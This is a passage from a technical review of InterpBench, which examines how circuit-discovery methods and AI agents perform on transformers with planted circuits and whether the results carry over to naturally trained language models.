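A p-value of 0.099 is not enough to support the claim that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. It means only that the comparison on 16 models did not establish a difference. To show that the two methods perform about equally well, the team would have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter, then check that the data rule out anything larger.

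The 16 models provide fewer than 16 independent pieces of evidence, because some of them are closely related. The earlier version of Tan and colleagues' paper sorts them into ten groups whose members have matching programs or circuits. With one model from each group, no p-value could be lower than 0.002.

### EAP and the small gradients

Gupta and colleagues found that the SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until IIA and SIIA reached 100%. They suggest this could explain why EAP and SP did worse than ACDC, which uses interventions instead of gradients. EAP-IG also uses gradients, but the small gradients do not seem to hurt its performance.

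This explanation is incomplete because AUROC depends only on the order of the edges, so dividing every EAP score by a thousand would leave it unchanged. Small gradients would matter if they shrank some scores much more than others, if rounding errors changed the order, or if every score fell below the lowest threshold that the team tried. EAP's median of 0 makes the last possibility plausible. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and a true score of 0 would require EAP to rank every circuit edge below every edge outside the circuit. But if EAP returned no edges at any threshold, the curve would never leave its starting point and the area under it would be 0.

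Tan and colleagues later reran all five methods on the same 16 models. In one version of their evaluation, they drew the ROC curves over every possible score threshold. The table compares those results with the 2024 medians. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and the behaviour gap measures how far the circuits' outputs are from the full model's (lower is better).

| Method | Median edge AUROC, 2024 | Median edge AUROC, rerun | Mean average precision, rerun | Mean behaviour gap, rerun |
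|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.959 | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.910 | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0 | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Edge SP | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Node SP | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

EAP's score rose from 0 to 0.960, overtaking both versions of SP. The rerun may have differed from the original in other ways, but this increase is strong evidence that the 2024 result came mostly from how the team computed the curves. ACDC and EAP-IG still rank highest, and which one comes first depends on the metric. Edge SP has the second-smallest behaviour gap despite its low AUROC, so a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without matching the planted edges.

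The small-gradient explanation could be tested directly by comparing EAP's estimate for each edge with the measured effect of intervening on that edge. Running EAP on copies of the models saved earlier in training would show whether its ranking gets worse as the gradients shrink. The two regression tasks would be a useful control because the slope of mean absolute error stays the same size however small the error gets, while the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks in any classifier that becomes confident of the right answer, with or without SIIT.

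Also, a method with a high AUROC can still miss much of the circuit. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to no more edges than the planted circuit has, EAP found a median of 59% of the planted edges, EAP-IG found 58% and ACDC found 56%.

### CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues used InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, a method that needs neither interventions nor gradients through the model. It records the activations of each component on many inputs, then uses linear regression to predict them from the activations of earlier components. The regression penalizes large coefficients (the lasso), which sets most of them to zero, and the nonzero coefficients become the circuit's edges.

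Over the 16 main tasks and IOI, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 wrong edges per task, counting both missed edges and wrongly included ones. EAP-IG averaged 2.98 and EAP averaged 3.61. CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG and 33.7 for EAP. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso averaged 2.84 wrong edges but was 3.7 times slower than the linear one.

Yin and colleagues describe this as matching the accuracy of the best existing methods with less computation. The speed gain is clear, but all three methods have low accuracy. Missed edges account for 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the 16 main tasks, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. Their counts of planted edges imply that a method that always returned an empty circuit would average 3.31 wrong edges on those tasks. EAP averages 3.08, only slightly better, while CircuitLasso averages 2.35 and EAP-IG 2.19.

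EAP-IG found one edge and missed the other in all nine two-edge circuits. CircuitLasso did the same in seven and missed both edges in the other two. This regular pattern may mean that neither method could return a certain kind of edge in this set-up. If so, some of their agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy. On task 13, which is to find the trend in a number sequence, all three methods missed every planted edge and added two wrong ones.

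IOI also strongly affects the averages. The published means imply about 16 wrong edges each for CircuitLasso and EAP-IG on that task, but only 12 for EAP.

### Graph Circuit Learning and traces of the training

ACDC, EAP, SP and CircuitLasso analyze each model from scratch. Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), from Tan and colleagues, instead trains a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, on models with planted circuits. The network learns to predict whether each edge belongs to the circuit from gradients and the edge's activations on clean and corrupted inputs. It then makes the same prediction for models outside its training set.

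On the 16 main models, which the team kept out of training, GCL had a median edge AUROC of 0.946. Without message passing, the network scored each edge using only that edge's features, and the median was 0.926. The difference is not much larger than the variation between random seeds, about 0.014 for each version. In the evaluation over all thresholds, where the team selected a different configuration, the medians were 0.945 and 0.858. The structure of the graph seems to help, but it isn't clear how much. The earlier version of the paper gave medians of 0.902 and 0.825, after the team had chosen the best of 14 configurations by their test scores.

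Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, which explains the predictions of graph neural networks. For each model, they trained a small network to score edges using the model's weights, so that corrupting the signals on low-scoring edges should leave the model's output the same. PGExplainer's median was 0.950, slightly above GCL's, even though it used planted circuits only to choose its settings. Its median fell to 0.887 over all thresholds. Both methods scored below ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP in that evaluation.

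GCL may have learned to recognise traces of SIIT rather than circuits, since every model it was trained and tested on came from SIIT. The strictness loss favours constant outputs from nodes outside the circuit, so a network that takes clean and corrupted activations as input could learn to reject any edge whose signal barely changes between the two. This would work well on SIIT models, but in a naturally trained model many nodes may vary with the input without affecting the task. Keeping related programs out of the training set doesn't solve the problem, because the models for unrelated programs were also trained with SIIT.

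CircuitLasso could benefit from the same shortcut, since a component that never changes can't help predict anything. Yin and colleagues discuss a similar problem in causal discovery, where some methods did well on synthetic data just by sorting variables by their variance. They argue that CircuitLasso doesn't have this problem because the model's architecture fixes the order of the components. That order determines the direction of the edges, but variance could still reveal which components belong to the circuit.

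However, GCL may not need a shortcut, because its inputs include everything needed to calculate EAP's score, and EAP reaches 0.960 without training on planted circuits. GCL's circuits have a large behaviour gap (0.179), which could mean that GCL matches the planted labels without capturing what the edges do, but EAP's gap is nearly as large.

A simple check would be to rank edges by how much their signals differ between clean and corrupted inputs, ignoring any effect on the output. If this ranking alone reached an AUROC close to 0.95, a high AUROC on InterpBench would be weak evidence that a method can find circuits. Another check would be to train models in which nodes outside the circuit carry plenty of information about the input that later layers don't use, then see whether GCL still rejects those nodes. Tan and colleagues have tested GCL only on synthetic models and leave larger, real-world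 ones to future work.

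## How the models compare with naturally trained transformers

Results on InterpBench are most useful if they carry over to networks not trained to contain a particular circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared SIIT models with transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks, examining both the models' weights and the effects of pruning.

### Weights and pruning curves

The weight comparison uses one task, frac_prevs, and one matrix, the output weights of the first layer's MLP. The team made a histogram of these weights for each model and calculated the KL divergence between the histograms. For the pruning comparison, they ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. They then measured how closely the models' curves of accuracy against threshold correlated, averaging over five tasks.

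| Model compared with the naturally trained one | Divergence of weight histograms (lower is closer) | Correlation of pruning curves (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Plain IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |

Both measures put SIIT models much closer to naturally trained models than Tracr models are. The histogram result is weaker evidence, because a histogram only records how often each value occurs. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but would almost certainly break the model. Histograms may also reflect the random starting weights as much as anything the model learned. An untrained network would be a useful control, and so would a second natural model trained from a different seed, which would show whether 0.16 is small. The comparison does establish that SIIT models don't have weight matrices that are mostly zeros,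 as Tracr models do.

The pruning curves are more informative about behaviour, but correlation can overstate how similar they are. Accuracy tends to fall in any model as ACDC removes more of it, so even unrelated models should correlate somewhat. Correlation also ignores the level of the curves, so a model whose accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.6 can correlate perfectly with one that falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by averaging accuracy over the thresholds for all 16 main tasks, and the SIIT and natural models are again the most similar pair.

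Models trained with plain IIT are slightly closer to naturally trained ones than SIIT models are on both measures. The team suggests this is because IIT leaves the nodes outside the circuit unconstrained, but they consider the differences too small for substantial claims. If the pattern is real, the strictness loss makes the models a little less natural but their circuits easier to trust.

These figures also don't come from the published models. For this comparison, the team trained new models with Tracr's own architecture, matching each node to its counterpart, so that extra edges wouldn't distort the results. The published frac_prevs model has eight nodes outside its circuit, but a version with one head per layer would have only two. The strictness loss therefore had fewer nodes to constrain in the models that the team tested for realism, and the published models could be less like naturally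 trained ones.

### What these models lack

The natural models in these comparisons are small transformers trained on the same toy tasks, so even a perfect match would not show that InterpBench's models resemble language models. Each InterpBench model has one algorithmic circuit, while a language model needs many to predict the next word. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the models have too few features to show superposition. This was also one of their criticisms of Tracr, and SIIT doesn't solve it.

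The RASP-derived circuits are also much smaller, averaging 1.94 components, compared with 26 attention heads in the IOI circuit found by hand. The frac_prevs model has 110 edges, while GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 when counted the same way.

Tan and colleagues point out another difference, which is that the Tracr-derived models have no normalisation layers. In most language models, a component reads the residual stream only after a normalisation step has rescaled it according to its overall size. If one component adds a large vector to the stream, it therefore changes how strongly later components read everything else. Without normalisation, the connection from component $i$ to component $j$ is a fixed linear map,

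$$W_I^{j}\, W_O^{i}$$

where $W_O^{i}$ writes the output of $i$ to the stream and $W_I^{j}$ reads it into $j$. In a typical language model, this holds only up to a rescaling that depends on the input. Methods that score edges from the weights, such as Tan and colleagues' version of PGExplainer, may therefore have an advantage on InterpBench.

Planted circuits are also much easier to pick out than natural ones. In 15 of the 16 main tasks, and in the IOI model, swapping any single circuit node has a larger effect than swapping any single node outside the circuit. Ranking nodes by this effect would therefore find all the planted nodes in these models. It would fail on the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where a quarter of the circuit's nodes have effects no larger than 0.008, the median for nodes outside it.

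Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small spreads the task over more components or has more redundancy. Some of the overlap could also come from mistakes in the published circuit. Either way, a method may work on models where swapping a single node reveals its importance, yet fail on a model where several heads can do the same job.

A naturally trained model may have more than one correct circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the input. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each extraction three times, which produced 75 circuits.

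The circuits had different edges but seemed to perform the same computation. For example, edges that ACDC found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits also differed between repeated runs under the same conditions. Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods may be sampling from a set of equally valid circuits. InterpBench scores every method against a single circuit per model, which makes sense only because its training discourages alternative circuits.

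### Models with several circuits

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make planted circuits more realistic by putting several in the same model. They started with four tasks: deciding whether a string of brackets balances, deciding whether it has more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing any token that has already appeared. They trained each circuit into a separate transformer to check that it was learnable, then combined tasks in one model.

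In the combined models, the first token of each input identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits use separate attention heads but share MLPs. Anders hoped that this sharing would naturally produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in real networks. The training therefore doesn't force individual neurons to take on several roles.

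Combining tasks caused a problem for interchange interventions. If a swap changes the task token, the rest of the input may contain symbols that don't exist in the new task. For example, a bracket-balancing circuit has no correct output for the letter "c". The team replaced such symbols with random valid ones, which keeps the high-level model's answer well defined but makes part of the input arbitrary.

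Anders ran out of time to check whether the neurons were polysemantic or to test sparse autoencoders on the models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, aiming to make each feature interpretable. The models may also have too few tasks for superposition. Anders notes that superposition requires more features than the model has room for, so producing it would mean adding many more tasks or shrinking the residual stream.

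Even if someone runs the test, a negative result could be hard to interpret. If a sparse autoencoder doesn't find the features that the planted circuits are supposed to use, the autoencoder may have failed, or SIIT may not have planted those features. Anders and Garriga-Alonso raise this problem but don't solve it.

A supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), could help separate the two explanations. It uses the high-level model to learn which directions in the activations carry a given variable. If swapping those directions changed the output as the high-level model predicts, the variable would be present, and the autoencoder would be the more likely cause of the failure. If DAS failed too, the cause would remain unclear. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on ordinary language models and found that DAS did best, while sparse autoencoder features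 were no better than the model's raw neurons. This makes it plausible that the autoencoder failed, but it doesn't show that the planting worked.

### The worst-case argument

Gupta and colleagues accept that a method that succeeds on InterpBench may not succeed on larger models. But they argue that if a method can't find an accurate circuit in a tiny model with one task, it won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. They call this a worst-case analysis, though "easy case" might be a better name, since the argument depends on InterpBench models being easier to analyze than advanced language models.

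InterpBench is easier in many ways because the circuits are small, each model has one task, and the planted nodes stand out. But the argument holds only if InterpBench is easier in every way that affects the method. SIIT could create difficulties that natural models don't have, and the models' very small gradients may be one.

The joint ablation results suggest that a method may also score low because the planted circuit is incomplete. A low score is therefore reason to investigate a method, but not enough to reject it.

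One way to investigate is to run the method on natural, IIT and SIIT models with the same task and architecture, then measure how well the circuits it finds reproduce each model's behaviour. This measurement doesn't require a known circuit, so it works on all three. If the method did badly only on the SIIT model, SIIT training would be the likely cause. Gupta and colleagues already trained sets of models like this for their realism tests.

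### Scores on an SIIT model and on language models

The best direct evidence on transfer comes from MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller and colleagues, who include Gupta and Arcuschin, tested circuit discovery methods on four language models and on a new IOI model trained with SIIT. This model has the same dimensions as InterpBench's IOI model and took 70 hours to train on an H100 GPU. They included it because its circuit is known, so they could check whether a method had found every part that matters.

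They scored the SIIT model by edge AUROC. The language models have no known circuit, so there they measured how well each method's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Let $m$ be the difference between the scores that a model gives to two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ taken from a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $\emptyset$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full network on this measure has a faithfulness of 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) adds up the departures from 1 over circuits of different sizes:

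$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

$k$ is the share of the network's edges that the circuit may keep. The team approximated the integral using ten values of $k$, from 0.1% to 100%. A lower integral is better.

The methods include EAP with three kinds of replacement activation, which are values from an altered input, averages, and values learned to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. One version of EAP-IG interpolates between the model's inputs, and another interpolates between its internal activations. Exact edge patching intervenes on each edge separately instead of estimating the effect from gradients. Node attribution applies EAP to nodes. The information flow routes method compares activations without intervening on them, and uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges. The table gives the IOI results, with dashes where the team didn't run a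 method because it required too much computation.

| Method | Edge AUROC, SIIT model (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, Gemma-2 | CMD, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
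| EAP, altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

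The rankings of circuit discovery methods on the SIIT model and on the language models agree only partly. EAP-IG with activations comes first on the SIIT model and first or close to first on every language model. But EAP-IG with inputs, which Mueller and colleagues rate best overall, ties with information flow routes on the SIIT model, even though information flow routes does worse than random on two of the language models.

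Seven methods have IOI scores for all five models. Rank correlations between these scores, calculated from the published figures, are 0.93 or higher for any two language models, but only 0.47 to 0.67 between the SIIT model and the language models. These numbers are rough because there are only seven methods and several ties, but the SIIT model clearly differs from the others in how the methods rank.

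This doesn't necessarily mean the model is unusual, because the two kinds of score measure different things. They can conflict even on the same models, as edge SP's results in Tan and colleagues' rerun showed. The choice of replacement activation may also matter. CMD ablates edges using altered inputs, which favours methods that did the same when choosing edges, as Mueller and colleagues point out. AUROC gives no such advantage, and EAP with averages does better on AUROC. Calculating CMD for the SIIT model too would show how much of the difference comes from the measure.

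Exact edge patching is the clearest challenge to the worst-case argument. It scores lowest on the SIIT model, below random, but highest on GPT-2 small, so rejecting it for failing on the planted circuit would have been a mistake.

The reason for the low score is unclear. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and they note that it can miss the effects of ablating several edges together. Neither explains very well why the method would rank circuit edges below the rest. Reversing the ranking would change the AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72, so the treatment of positive and negative effects is worth checking. The result also comes from one SIIT model, and random scores averaged 0.44 over three seeds instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little.

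### AI agents as circuit explainers

Khan and colleagues study a different task, explaining what the components of a known circuit do. In their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, an AI agent receives one of the 84 RASP-derived models, its planted circuit and some example inputs and outputs. The agent examines each component, proposes a role for it and tests that role with interventions, trying up to three hypotheses. It then describes each component and the overall task.

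They also ran three of the agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues worked out reference answers through their own interventions, and three people rated each agent's descriptions. The table's description scores give full credit for a correct description and half credit for a partly correct one. The Llama score is calculated from the published counts.

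| Model running the agent | Task accuracy, InterpBench | Description score, InterpBench | Correct, partly correct and wrong, Llama | Description score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.83 | 0.59 | 1, 2, 7 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.75 |

Gemini identified InterpBench tasks most accurately but scored by far the lowest on Llama. This reversal is a little smaller than task accuracy suggests, because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. On component descriptions, which are closer to what the raters judged in Llama, Gemini and Claude scored almost the same on InterpBench. Claude and GPT-5.4 both scored higher on Llama than on InterpBench, so the natural circuit wasn't harder for every agent. But the scores aren't strictly comparable, because AI judges graded the InterpBench descriptions and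 Khan and colleagues kept the lower of two grades.

On Llama, Gemini often concluded that a component mattered because it seemed important under the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. But intervening on some of these components in the Llama circuit has little effect, because they are redundant. InterpBench would rarely penalise this mistake, because training makes nearly every component in a planted circuit matter.

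However, one circuit can't show how well any of these agents explain natural models in general. The ten components aren't ten independent tests, since a single bad habit, such as trusting the logit lens, can lead an agent to misdescribe several of them. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 depends on two components. Gemini might lead again on a circuit without misleading signals, but finding out would require many natural circuits with reliable reference answers, and InterpBench hasn't made those easier to obtain.
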